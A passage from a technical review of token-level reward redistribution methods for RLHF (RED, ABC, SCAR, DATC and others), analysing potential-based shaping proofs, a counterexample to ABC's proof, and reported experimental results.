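Shuffling DATC's weights among the tokens of each response removed the whole gain, so the gain depended on which tokens got the larger weights. When Hu and colleagues used only the size of the two gradients in $d_t$ and ignored their direction, the reward-model score fell to −4.02, below the model's score of 3.75 before reinforcement learning. This suggests that weighting by size alone, as P2T does, can be harmful with this kind of reward model.

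RED did worse than plain GRPO on every measure. This is consistent with the finding that most ordinary reward models of up to 8 billion parameters score prefixes with near-chance accuracy. But Li and colleagues designed and tested RED with PPO and RLOO, and it may work poorly with GRPO.

### Sentences first, then tokens

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use the reward model to assign credit to sentences but not to tokens. They argue that a noisy preference between whole responses contains too little information to split credit reliably among single tokens.

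One method replaces each sentence with several variants and uses the changes in the final score to estimate which direction of change in meaning affects the score for that sentence. A bargaining formula then gives each sentence a positive share of the final score, with larger shares for sentences whose directions agree with the others. The reward model scores complete responses with one sentence rewritten, which should be closer to its training data than SCAR's texts with gaps.

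Within each sentence, a small network divides the reward among the tokens. It trains alongside the policy during reinforcement learning. Its shares are also positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the final score.

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4o mini compare the results. Their method won 51.5% of comparisons with ABC and lost 38.0%. Against SCAR, it won about 48% and lost 43.1%. The full method also beat a version that only divided the reward among sentences, by 54.5% to 35.4%, so the token split helped. But at high learning rates, a version with only the token split became unstable more easily than one with only the sentence split.

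### Direct comparisons

Cao and colleagues and Koo and colleagues tested Shapley-based rewards directly against attention. SCAR beat ABC in all of its tests, while untuned SHAP won on one dataset and lost on the other. Of these methods, only SCAR kept both positive and negative signs, which may explain the difference, although the tasks and models also differed. Chen and colleagues' results agree with SCAR's, since their method beat ABC by more than it beat SCAR.

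None of these experiments tested gradients against attention or Shapley values, so we don't know whether gradients give better token credit than either. Each comparison was also run by people who developed one of the methods, and they may have tuned it more carefully than the baselines.

| Method | Signs within one response | Extra cost | Test setting | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR | opposite signs possible | reward-model calls grow with the square of the number of units | film reviews, summaries and dialogue; PPO | sparse reward, even split, ABC |
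| SHAP and LIME (Koo and colleagues) | same sign, after a softmax | up to $k^2$ reward-model passes for $k$ tokens, plus 25 short training trials for tuned weights | dialogue and general instructions; PPO | sparse reward, attention |
| P2T | same sign within a step | one backward pass per scored text | mathematics, code and image questions, with a process reward model; GRPO | GRPO, PRIME, SPRO |
| DATC | same sign, unequal weights | one backward pass; 5.7% to 9.1% more processor time | general instructions; GRPO | GRPO, P2T, RED |
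| S2T-RLHF | same sign | one reward-model call per rewritten sentence, plus a small network | dialogue; PPO | sparse reward, ABC, SCAR |

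## Does splitting the reward change what the policy learns?

RED's rewards leave the best policy unchanged even when the prefix scores are meaningless, although bad scores can make training noisier or push it in the wrong direction for a while. ABC and SCAR also preserve each response's total reward, but with PPO they can make a worse response more probable than a better one. If the training algorithm uses only the total reward, as RLOO and GRPO normally do, none of these methods has any effect on training.

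### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards can change what an agent learns. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent was trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It received a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one kind of extra reward is always safe. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state, and rewards each step with the change in potential:

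$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the state before the action $a$, $s'$ is the state after it, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 1, an agent that rides in a circle gains nothing, because its losses on the way out cancel its earnings on the way back.

By the theorem, adding $F$ to the original reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. The extra rewards lower the value of every action available in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the actions keep their order. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the values under any policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues showed that no other form of extra reward preserves the best policies in every decision process.

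Without discounting, the potential has to be zero once the episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by adding up the extra rewards over an episode. With $\gamma = 1$, they come to

$$\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$$

The starting potential is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential depends on where it ends up. In Grześ's example, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, while another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting potential of zero, the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the worse outcome. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops removes the problem.

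### Return equivalence

A second argument relies only on the total reward. Li and colleagues take it from RUDDER, a 2019 method for learning from delayed rewards. Two decision processes have the same best policies if they differ only in how they distribute rewards over time and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. This holds even if the reward for a step depends on events outside the current state.

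This is true almost by definition, since the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. A particular training algorithm still may not find that policy.

In text generation, a simple test connects the two arguments. The derivation below is not taken from a paper. A given prefix can be reached only by writing its tokens in order. Suppose each token's new reward depends only on the text up to and including that token, and the new and original totals for a response differ only by a constant for the prompt. Then the differences between the new and original rewards, summed up to any point in the response, depend only on the prefix at that point. Subtracting the constant from this sum gives a potential that is zero at the end of every response, so the new rewards are a case of potential-based shaping.

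RED meets both conditions. ABC and SCAR meet only the condition on totals, because their reward for a token also depends on the text after it.

### RED's proof

RED's reward is the differenced prefix score, $d_t = f_t - f_{t-1}$, where $f_t$ is the prefix score after token $t$. Take the prefix score as the potential of every unfinished response, and zero as the potential of a finished one. The sparse reward is zero before the last token, so the shaped reward there is

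$$0 + f_t - f_{t-1} = d_t$$

At the last token, the sparse reward is the final score $f_T$, and the potential drops from $f_{T-1}$ to zero:

$$f_T + 0 - f_{T-1} = d_T$$

RED's rewards are therefore exactly the sparse reward plus shaping. When RED mixes its differences with the sparse reward, the potential is $\beta_c f_t$, where $\beta_c$ is the mixing weight. The KL penalty is the same before and after shaping, so it doesn't affect this argument.

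Li and colleagues make both the shaping argument and the return-equivalence argument. In their shaping proof, they use the prefix score as the potential but do not state that the potential must be zero at the end of the response. If the finished response kept its potential of $f_T$, the last token would get a reward of $2f_T - f_{T-1}$, and the total would count the final score twice. Responses would still rank in the same order, but the KL penalty would have half the relative weight. RED's actual formula avoids this double counting.

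A plausible implementation error would change what the policy learns. Suppose a developer leaves the full final score on the end token and adds the differences on all earlier tokens. The total reward is then $f_T + f_{T-1} - f_0$, so the policy also gains from a high score just before the end, where training never constrained the reward model's scores.

Li and colleagues also call RED's rewards non-Markovian, meaning that they depend on more than the current state, because each reward uses the scores of two successive prefixes. But the longer prefix contains the shorter one, so it determines both scores, and rewards in a standard Markov decision process may depend on the states before and after an action. RED therefore doesn't need the more general framework that Li and colleagues borrow from RUDDER.

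A separate derivation in their appendix does have an error. It connects RED to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and it gives the best policy's probability for each token as proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\,\exp(d_t/\beta)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. This formula leaves out the rewards still to come. If it were right, changing the prefix scores would change the best policy, contrary to the shaping theorem. Adding the value of the longer prefix to $d_t$ makes the intermediate prefix scores cancel.

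### The prefix score as a baseline

The theorem concerns the best policy, but training may stop well before reaching it. RED's effect on individual updates depends on how the algorithm computes advantages.

The reward-to-go from token $t$ is $f_T$ with the sparse reward and $f_T - f_{t-1}$ with RED. RED therefore subtracts the score of the prefix that was already there before the policy chose the token. Like RLOO's baseline, this score doesn't depend on the token chosen at that step, so subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged. The reason is that the probabilities of all possible tokens sum to 1, so the gradient of that sum is zero:

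$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,f_{t-1} = f_{t-1}\,\nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t) = 0$$

Meaningless prefix scores therefore add no bias to these updates, but they can add variance. Suppose the policy has written "It is" and gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" equal probability. The finished answer scores 2.0 with "Canberra" and −2.0 with "Sydney", and the prefix "It is" scores −1.2. The last two columns show how far each sample pushes the policy towards "Canberra", measured by the gradient for the log odds of the two words. These numbers were calculated for this report.

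| Sampled word | Reward-to-go, sparse | Reward-to-go, RED | Push towards "Canberra", sparse | Push towards "Canberra", RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Sydney | −2.0 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The average update is the same with and without RED, but with RED the update varies from sample to sample. The true expected score in this example is zero, and a prefix score of zero would have added no variance. If all the final scores were 5 points higher and the prefix score were 5, subtracting the prefix score would greatly reduce the variance.

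At $\lambda = 1$, PPO also subtracts the value model's prediction, so the prefix score and the prediction form a single baseline. Errors in either cannot bias the expected policy gradient. In practice, PPO's limits on update size and its normalization of advantages complicate this, but they also do so with the sparse reward.

### When prefix scores cause bias

Li and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.95$, and below 1 the advantage also depends on predictions at later prefixes. RED's effect is then easiest to see by combining the prefix score and the value model's prediction into one number. The derivation is worked here. Write $V'$ for the value model trained on RED's rewards, $f(s)$ for the score of prefix $s$, and

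$$U(s) = f(s) + V'(s)$$

PPO's one-step error for any token before the last becomes

$$\delta_t = f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_t) + V'(s_{t+1}) - V'(s_t) = U(s_{t+1}) - U(s_t)$$

At the last token, it is $f_T - U(s_T)$. These are the errors that ordinary PPO would compute from the sparse reward if its value model predicted $U$. Adding them up with the usual weights gives

$$A_t = \lambda^{T-t} f_T + (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, U(s_{t+k}) - U(s_t)$$

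The final term is a baseline and causes no bias. The predictions in the sum are made after token $t$, so they can depend on which token the policy chose. Errors in them can favor the wrong token, except at $\lambda = 1$, where the sum disappears.

Suppose a word raises the next prefix score by 3 points, a typical change per token in the Llama reward model measured earlier, but has no effect on the expected final score. Until the value model learns to correct for this, the word's advantage is too high. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the error is 0.15 if the score falls back immediately and about 2.8 if it stays 3 points too high for 50 tokens.

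The value model can correct such errors because its training target becomes $f_T - f(s)$, so a prefix score that is 3 points too high lowers the target by 3 points. If the value model predicts this target perfectly, the prefix scores cancel and the advantages are the same as with a perfect value model and the sparse reward. But to do this, the value model has to reproduce every meaningless jump in the prefix scores with the opposite sign. The proof by Li and colleagues that shaping leaves advantages unchanged uses exact values, so it doesn't cover a network's estimates.

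Ordinary PPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ is biased too, because its value model is also inaccurate. RED reduces this bias if $U$ is closer to the true expected final score than the ordinary value model would be at the same stage of training, and increases it if $U$ is further away.

Li and colleagues tested whether RED tolerates inaccurate rewards by adding random noise to the token rewards and subtracting the total noise from the last one. RED still did better than the sparse reward when the noise was as large as the normal variation in the token rewards. But apart from the effects of PPO's clipping and normalization, noise that averages zero and is independent of the chosen tokens doesn't change the expected advantage at any $\lambda$. The test therefore shows that RED tolerates variance, but not that it tolerates prefix scores that consistently favor the wrong words.

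### Shaping as a starting value function

Shaping had been related to the value function before RED. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two learners that each learn a value for every action in every state. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives only the original rewards but starts with the potential included in its action values. Given the same experience, both make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad class of policies they also behave identically.

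The combined prediction $U$ gives a similar result for PPO, which is also worked here. Fitting $V'$ to the shaped reward-to-go minimizes

$$\big(V'(s) - (f_T - f(s))\big)^2 = \big(U(s) - f_T\big)^2$$

with the KL penalties left out for brevity. The right side is the ordinary value loss for a model that predicts $U$. RED with PPO is therefore equivalent to ordinary PPO in which the frozen reward model's prefix score is permanently added to the value model's output. The policy and value updates are identical, provided the implementation doesn't clip or rescale individual rewards. With mixing, the added score is $\beta_c f(s)$.

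RED therefore gives a first guess at the expected final score of each prefix, which the value model then corrects. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value under the best policy, because the remaining values are then zero everywhere, which leaves little to learn. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent had to cross a grid, and 80% of its attempted moves succeeded. Ng and colleagues based the potential on the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is roughly the expected number of moves remaining.

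Chan and colleagues describe RUDDER as having a similar aim, to redistribute reward so that the expected future reward is always zero. RED could achieve this only if its prefix scores equaled the expected final scores. Based on the earlier measurements, that is unlikely for most ordinary reward models.

Li and colleagues also interpret the prompt's score, $f_0$, as a form of initialization, and say that RED encourages exploration on prompts with positive scores and caution on prompts with negative ones. RED's rewards alone can't produce this effect, because they are differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt can make a negative $f_0$ positive without changing any of those differences.

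### Does ABC's proof hold?

Chan and colleagues argue that ABC's attention-weighted rewards are also potential-based shaping. Their potential is the final score multiplied by the attention on all the tokens so far:

$$\Phi(s_{t+1}) = r(x,y)\sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_i$$

The change in this quantity at token $t$ is $\alpha_t\, r(x,y)$, which is ABC's reward. But a potential has to be a function of the prefix alone, and both the final score and the attention weights depend on later tokens. The prefix "It is" would have a different potential depending on whether "Canberra" or "Sydney" followed.

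Chan and colleagues try to deal with this in their proof by defining the final score as the score of the response that the policy would go on to write. If the policy always chose its most probable token, each prefix would lead to one response. But when the policy tries a different token, the completion changes, and so do the score and the attention weights, so the difference between the two potentials no longer equals ABC's reward. They suggest taking expectations when the policy samples its tokens, but the algorithm uses the score and attention weights of the one sampled response.

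The potential also ends at the full final score when it should end at zero, so the added rewards sum to $r(x,y)$. A true shaping term would sum to the same value for every response to a prompt, so it could not favor one response over another. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposition would not hold at $\beta_c = 1$, where only the attention-based rewards remain, although that setting gave the highest average reward in their film-review test. Mixing ABC's rewards with the sparse reward keeps the total at $r(x,y)$ and makes it possible to set the final potential to zero, but it does not remove the dependence on future tokens.

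### A counterexample

This dependence can reverse a preference. Suppose, for example, that a response has two tokens and the policy always writes the same first one. For the second, it can choose A, which gives a final score of 1.0, or B, which gives 0.8. The reward model puts 20% of its attention on the second token if it is A and 90% if it is B.

| Second token | Final score | Attention on it | Reward for first token, $\beta_c = 1$ | Reward for second token, $\beta_c = 1$ | Reward for second token, $\beta_c = 0.5$ |
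|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

PPO computes the second token's advantage from its reward-to-go, which here is just its own reward. The value model can't correct the comparison because it predicts before the choice, from the same prefix in both cases. The policy therefore learns to write B, although A gives the better response.

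With mixing, the second token's reward is $1 - 0.8\beta_c$ for A and $0.8 - 0.08\beta_c$ for B. B's reward is larger whenever $\beta_c$ is above about 0.28.

The missing part of A's reward is on the first token, which gets 0.80 if A follows and 0.08 if B does. The reward-to-go leaves out earlier rewards because a token is assumed not to affect them, but in ABC it can affect them. Leaving out the first token's reward therefore removes information about the choice between A and B.

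The totals are still 1.0 and 0.8, so return equivalence holds, and a policy that maximizes expected total reward would choose A. An algorithm that multiplied every token's gradient by the total reward would also learn to choose A. PPO doesn't do this, so preserving the total doesn't guarantee that PPO will move towards the better response.

The result also depends on where zero falls on the reward model's scale, which is arbitrary. If both final scores were 4 points lower, the second token would get −0.60 for A and −2.88 for B, and PPO would prefer A. Subtracting the average score for the prompt before applying the attention weights would also fix this example, giving rewards of 0.02 for A and −0.09 for B. But with three or more choices, the second-best could still get a larger reward than the best.

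In a longer response, ABC's reward-to-go at $\beta_c = 1$ is the final score multiplied by the share of attention on the current and later tokens. Near the beginning, that share is close to 1 whatever the policy writes, so the distortion is small. Later in the response it can be large, and if the final score is positive, the policy can gain by writing text that moves attention towards the end. Chan and colleagues' experiments don't test how often the distortion reverses a preference in practice.

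### Other methods that depend on later tokens

The even split, which ABC and SCAR both test as a baseline, has a simpler form of the same problem. Suppose a response would score 1.0 whether it stopped at token 100 or continued to token 200. If the policy stops at token 100, the total reward from that token onward is 0.01. If it continues, that total is 101/200, or about 0.5, so PPO favors the longer response even though it is no better. When scores are negative, PPO favors stopping. Length limits can hide this effect. In the film-review test by Cao and colleagues, for example, every response had between 16 and 24 tokens.

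SCAR's Shapley values also depend on the whole response. Cao and colleagues show only that the token rewards sum to the original score. They call their proof an application of potential-based shaping but never construct a potential for each prefix. As in ABC, that equality preserves the best policy in principle but does not make PPO's reward-to-go reliable.

In the earlier medicine example, the response with the dangerous dose scores −2.0, and the correct explanation gets a Shapley value of 0.9. Without the dose, the explanation and closing line together score 1.6, and the explanation gets 1.4. Part of the harm from the dose therefore appears as a lower reward for the explanation that came before it. After the explanation, the reward-to-go is −2.9 if the policy writes the dose next and 0.2 if it writes the closing line, a gap of 3.1 instead of the true 3.6. PPO would still learn to avoid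 the dose here, but in other cases a phrase that scores well alone and poorly in context could get more credit than a better alternative.

SHAP and LIME, as Koo and colleagues use them, have the same problem because they calculate each token's share from the finished response. S2T-RLHF, which divides the final score among sentences, has it too. P2T would also have it if it split the score of a sequence-level reward model, because the gradient at each token depends on the rest of the text.

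DATC weights an advantage instead of splitting a reward, and its weights never reverse the advantage's sign. But the weights depend on the sampled tokens, so they can change the expected update. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) makes this point about token weights in general, and describes them as trading some bias for lower variance.

### Why RLOO and GRPO can cancel the split

RLOO and GRPO normally use only a response's total reward. With RED, that total is $f_T - f_0$, and $f_0$ is the same for every response in the group.

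For $K$ responses to one prompt, with $f_T^{(i)}$ as the final score of response $i$, the RLOO advantage is

$$A^{(i)} = \big(f_T^{(i)} - f_0\big) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\big(f_T^{(j)} - f_0\big) = f_T^{(i)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} f_T^{(j)}$$

This is exactly the advantage without RED. In GRPO, subtracting the group average also removes $f_0$, and a constant shift doesn't change the standard deviation. The cancellation derived here holds for any mixing weight. ABC and SCAR keep the original total, so they don't change these advantages either.

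For example, if "It is Canberra" scores 2.0, "It is Sydney" scores −2.0 and the prompt scores −0.5, RED's totals are 2.5 and −1.5. With these two responses as the group, RED's totals and the original scores both give RLOO advantages of 4 and −4, and GRPO advantages of 1 and −1.

Li and colleagues, using four responses per prompt, nevertheless report different results for RLOO with and without RED. Either their implementation used the token rewards individually, or the differences came from random variation between training runs.

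One way to use the token rewards individually is to subtract the group's average from each token's reward-to-go. The advantage at token $t$ is then the usual advantage minus $(f_{t-1} - f_0)$. This remains unbiased in RLOO because the extra term doesn't depend on the chosen token. But without a value model to learn an offsetting prediction, all the noise in the prefix scores enters the updates. If prefix scores vary by several points while final scores differ by only one or two, most of the variation in the advantages could come from noise. This may be one reason RED did much worse than plain GRPO in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

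## How much better does training go with these rewards?

In the experiments that introduced them, ABC and RED usually raised the reward model's score faster or further than the sparse reward did. The gains ranged from large to almost nothing, and in RED's experiments ABC did worse than the sparse reward. Part of the benefit seems to come from spreading the reward over many tokens, whether or not the right tokens get it.

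### ABC on three tasks

Chan and colleagues presented ABC at ICML 2024 with PPO experiments on three tasks. In the smallest, GPT-2 completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with a reward model built from people's comparisons of summaries. For dialogue, they trained a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. To fit the larger models on one graphics card, they compressed them to 4 bits per parameter and trained only small added matrices.

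All methods used the same PPO settings within each task. The table gives the average reward over the whole training run, with 95% confidence intervals. Chan and colleagues ran each method ten times in the film-review experiment, but they don't give the number of runs for the other tasks.

| Task | Sparse reward | Even split | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
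| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

ABC had the highest average over the run on all three tasks, but on summaries the intervals overlap. This average reflects both how fast a policy improves and how good it becomes. On film reviews, ABC did better on both. It needed fewer than half as many steps to reach the best score of the sparse runs, and then exceeded it. It also earned more reward at almost every KL divergence from the starting model, so the gain did not come only from moving further from that model.

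For dialogue, Chan and colleagues also used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges pairs of responses. It preferred the ABC-trained model's responses to those of the model trained on the sparse reward in 69.3% of comparisons, with an error of 1.6 points. This is the best evidence for ABC, because the judge is separate from the reward model that supplied the rewards. But language-model judges tend to favor longer answers, and Chan and colleagues don't report response lengths.

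The value model's prediction error was also much lower with ABC, which the paper gives as a reason for the better training. Part of that drop would occur even if the predictions were no better in proportion to the rewards being predicted. With a sparse reward, the value model has to predict the whole final score right up to the last token, whereas with ABC the reward still to come shrinks towards zero along the response, and the errors shrink with it.

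### Long responses

Dense rewards helped most clearly when responses were longer. Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews into four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. As the length increased, training on the sparse reward became unstable, and runs often reached a good policy and then lost it. The sparse-reward runs that didn't fail did about as well as those on shorter reviews. Training with ABC or the even split stayed stable at every length.

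The even split contains no information about which tokens matter, so its stability must come only from having a reward at every token. PPO's advantage formula suggests how this helps. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a reward at the end of a 150-token response has a weight of about 0.0005 in the first token's advantage. If the same reward is spread evenly, about 13% of it enters that advantage, because the shares near the first token are discounted much less. The advantages of the opening tokens then directly reflect the score even while the value model is still poor.

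Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would give the first token the full score without any splitting, but would make the updates noisier. Chan and colleagues did not search widely for PPO settings, and they say other settings might have prevented some of the failures. The experiment therefore shows that the sparse reward is less robust under one set of PPO settings, which doesn't establish that long responses require dense rewards.

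### RED on three base models

Li and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One task used Nectar, a set of general prompts, each with seven responses ranked by GPT-4. The other was summarizing Reddit posts. The table shows the average reward on test prompts after PPO. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Task | Base model | Before PPO | Sparse reward | ABC | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
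| Nectar | LLaMA | −1.845 | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Nectar | LLaMA3 | 2.513 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
| Nectar | Qwen2.5 | −1.014 | 4.155 | not tested | 4.504 |
| Summaries | LLaMA | −0.051 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Summaries | LLaMA3 | −0.096 | 1.883 | 1.682 | 1.986 |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 | −3.022 | 0.623 | not tested | 1.668 |

RED scored highest in every row, but its lead over the sparse reward ranged from 0.004 to 2.02 points. An anonymous earlier draft, *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback*, also reports that RED raised GPT-J's test reward on summaries from 3.82 to 4.56.

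These results have no error margins, but one variant of RED gives an idea of the noise. It spreads the prompt's score evenly over the response. With LLaMA on Nectar, it scored 3.339 on the training prompts, against 3.345 for RED, but 2.772 on the test prompts, against 3.475 for RED. If two methods that did about equally well in training can differ by 0.7 in testing, RED's lead of 0.35 with Qwen2.5 on Nectar could be chance. Its lead with LLaMA is larger, at 2.02 points on the test prompts, though only 1.19 on the training prompts.

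Li and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare responses. Each cell in the next table gives wins and losses, and the remaining comparisons were mostly ties.

| Task | Base model | Sparse reward vs. before PPO | RED vs. before PPO | RED vs. sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | LLaMA | 33.5% / 31.5% | 59.5% / 20.5% | 33.0% / 19.5% |
| Nectar | LLaMA3 | 38.0% / 25.5% | 44.5% / 31.5% | 41.0% / 29.0% |
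| Nectar | Qwen2.5 | 28.5% / 22.0% | 33.5% / 28.5% | not reported |
| Summaries | LLaMA | 56.5% / 41.5% | 65.5% / 32.5% | 51.5% / 43.5% |
| Summaries | LLaMA3 | 79.0% / 19.5% | 78.5% / 21.5% | 51.5% / 46.0% |
| Summaries | Qwen2.5 | 61.5% / 30.5% | 67.0% / 23.0% | not reported |

The large improvement on Nectar occurred only with LLaMA, the oldest of the three models. With LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5, RED won more often against the starting model than the sparse reward did, but it also lost more often, so the margin hardly changed. Even with LLaMA, the direct comparison is less striking than the jump from 33.5% to 59.5%, because nearly half of the pairs were ties.

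RED won more direct comparisons than it lost against the sparse reward in all eleven set-ups that Li and colleagues tested, including some with RLOO and on a safety task. But every percentage is a multiple of half a point, which suggests about 200 comparisons per set-up, so RED's leads of 8 and 5.5 points on summaries could easily be chance. GPT-4 is also not an independent judge on Nectar, because the reward model was trained on GPT-4's rankings.

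The results of a small human study agree with GPT-4's. Twenty people answered ten questions per dataset, choosing the best of three responses, and could pick more than one. They selected RED's response 42.0% of the time on Nectar, compared with 23.5% for the sparse reward. On summaries, the rates were 46.5% and 36.5%. Li and colleagues don't state whether everyone saw the same ten questions. If so, each result depends on only ten prompts.

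In a separate questionnaire, 20 people judged whether RED's token rewards looked reasonable and accepted 97% of the examples. This seems to conflict with the near-chance accuracy of most ordinary reward models halfway through a response. But participants were asked to consider only the most important words, and they might also have accepted many attention-based or random rewards, which the study didn't show them as a control.

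### Helpfulness and harm

RED's results were more mixed on SafeRLHF, the task with separate reward models for helpfulness and harm. In the table, "fixed" means the policy trained on helpfulness minus harm with equal weights, and "adjusted" means training changed the weight of harm during the run. Each cell gives the sparse-reward result first, then the RED result.

| Algorithm and weighting | Base model | Helpfulness score | Harm score | Safe responses |
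|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed | LLaMA | 1.675 → 1.714 | 0.674 → 0.406 | 50.3% → 54.9% |
| PPO, adjusted | LLaMA | 1.382 → 1.549 | −0.184 → −0.280 | 67.2% → 67.3% |
| RLOO, fixed | LLaMA | 1.326 → 2.270 | 0.852 → 2.049 | 44.2% → 37.0% |
| PPO, fixed | LLaMA3 | 14.870 → 14.242 | −0.445 → −0.766 | 58.2% → 65.3% |
| PPO, adjusted | LLaMA3 | 15.363 → 16.571 | 0.033 → −0.102 | 51.6% → 57.3% |

RED lowered the harm score every time with PPO. RED more than doubled the harm score with RLOO, and the share of safe responses fell below the model's 45.1% before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues attribute this to RLOO, which they say fails to distinguish between the two objectives.

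The RLOO policy also did worse on the combined objective it was supposed to maximize. Helpfulness minus harm was 0.55 before training, 0.47 after training on the sparse reward and 0.22 with RED. The same difference fell slightly for PPO with LLaMA3 and fixed weights, from 15.3 to 15.0. GPT-4, told to put harmlessness first, still preferred RED's RLOO responses to the sparse ones by 20% to 12%, with the rest tied. RED therefore made this policy worse according to the harm model but not according to GPT-4.

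### Two missing details

Li and colleagues don't state how they calculated RLOO's advantages, so RED may have canceled out there, leaving only chance differences from ordinary RLOO.

The differences in reward score could be due to chance. On test prompts, RED raised RLOO's score from −0.079 to 0.253 on Nectar and from 0.202 to 0.205 on summaries. On training prompts, it lowered the score from 1.264 to 0.298 on Nectar and from 0.192 to 0.189 on summaries. A method that makes optimization easier should first raise the reward on the prompts used for training. But GPT-4 preferred RED's RLOO responses on Nectar by 52.0% to 31.5%, a gap too large to come from the choice of 200 test prompts. The gap could still come from differences between two training runs, or from an implementation that used the token rewards individually.

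The paper also doesn't report how the value model for PPO was initialized. This matters because RED with PPO is equivalent to adding the prefix score to the value model's output. A value model that began as a copy of the reward model would already produce the prefix scores, so the sparse-reward baseline would start with the same information as RED.

### Why did ABC help in one paper and hurt in another?

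On Nectar, ABC reduced the reward from 1.455 to −0.428 with LLaMA. With LLaMA3, ABC didn't improve the policy, and GPT-4 preferred the starting model in 52.5% of comparisons and the ABC model in 28.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that attention weights don't capture how much each token contributed to the score. This explanation fits the evidence against using attention as a measure of contribution, but it doesn't explain why ABC worked for Chan and colleagues.

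One plausible difference is the stability of the baseline. Chan and colleagues used batches of 4 to 16 responses, and some of their sparse runs failed, so a method that prevents failures could help a lot. Li and colleagues used eight responses on each of eight processors and added a supervised loss on example answers, which helps keep the policy from drifting. Their sparse PPO runs improved the reward on both tasks with all three models. ABC therefore had less instability to correct, while any misplaced credit could still do harm.

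Where zero falls on the reward scale may also matter, because ABC gives every token a reward with the same sign as the final score. The average rewards in Chan and colleagues' experiments were all above 5. LLaMA began its Nectar training at −1.845, so ABC gave the tokens in a typical response negative rewards. But LLaMA3 began at 2.513 and made no progress with ABC either, so the sign can't be the whole explanation.

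The harm was also less clear outside Nectar. On summaries with LLaMA, ABC earned a lower reward than sparse PPO but did better against the starting model, with 60.5% wins and 39.0% losses as judged by GPT-4. Implementation may also explain some of the disagreement, since Li and colleagues list one mixing weight for each task and don't say whether they used it for ABC too.

Results from a third group, Cao and colleagues, who developed SCAR, fall between the two. They reran ABC and the sparse reward with five seeds per task. They used Chan and colleagues' code for film reviews and dialogue, but had difficulty reproducing the summarization results and switched to a different implementation with a smaller model. In that summarization setup, ABC scored 2.85 on test prompts and the sparse reward scored 1.60.

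The judges saw much less difference between ABC and the sparse reward. On both summaries and dialogue, they preferred SCAR's responses to ABC's about as often as to the sparse reward's. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, these rates imply that ABC would beat the sparse reward in about 51% of comparisons on both tasks, far below the 69.3% in the original paper. Koo and colleagues also found that attention raised win rates by only about 3 and 4 points. ABC's typical benefit over a working baseline is therefore probably small.

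### Does the credit have to be correct?

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the even split improved the average reward on dialogue by 0.66, and ABC improved it by 0.77. The even split therefore achieved most of ABC's gain on that task without using any information about the tokens. On film reviews, however, it did worse than the sparse reward, and on summaries it made no difference.

Cao and colleagues got the opposite pattern, with the even split ahead of the sparse reward on film reviews and behind it on dialogue. One paper averaged the reward during training, while the other tested the finished policy. Sparse training on film reviews also varied a lot between seeds. Neither point fully explains the reversal on dialogue. Spreading the reward evenly can help, but not reliably.

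Li and colleagues' noise test is a different kind of control. RED still scored higher than the sparse reward on Nectar after they added random noise to its token rewards. (Their text names LLaMA as the model in this test, but the figure's caption names LLaMA3.)

That doesn't show that density alone is enough, because the noisy rewards still contain the original ones. A better control would shuffle RED's rewards among the tokens of each response, which would keep their sizes but change their placement. Li and colleagues don't report one, but Hu and colleagues shuffled the weights of their gradient method, DATC, and its whole gain disappeared.

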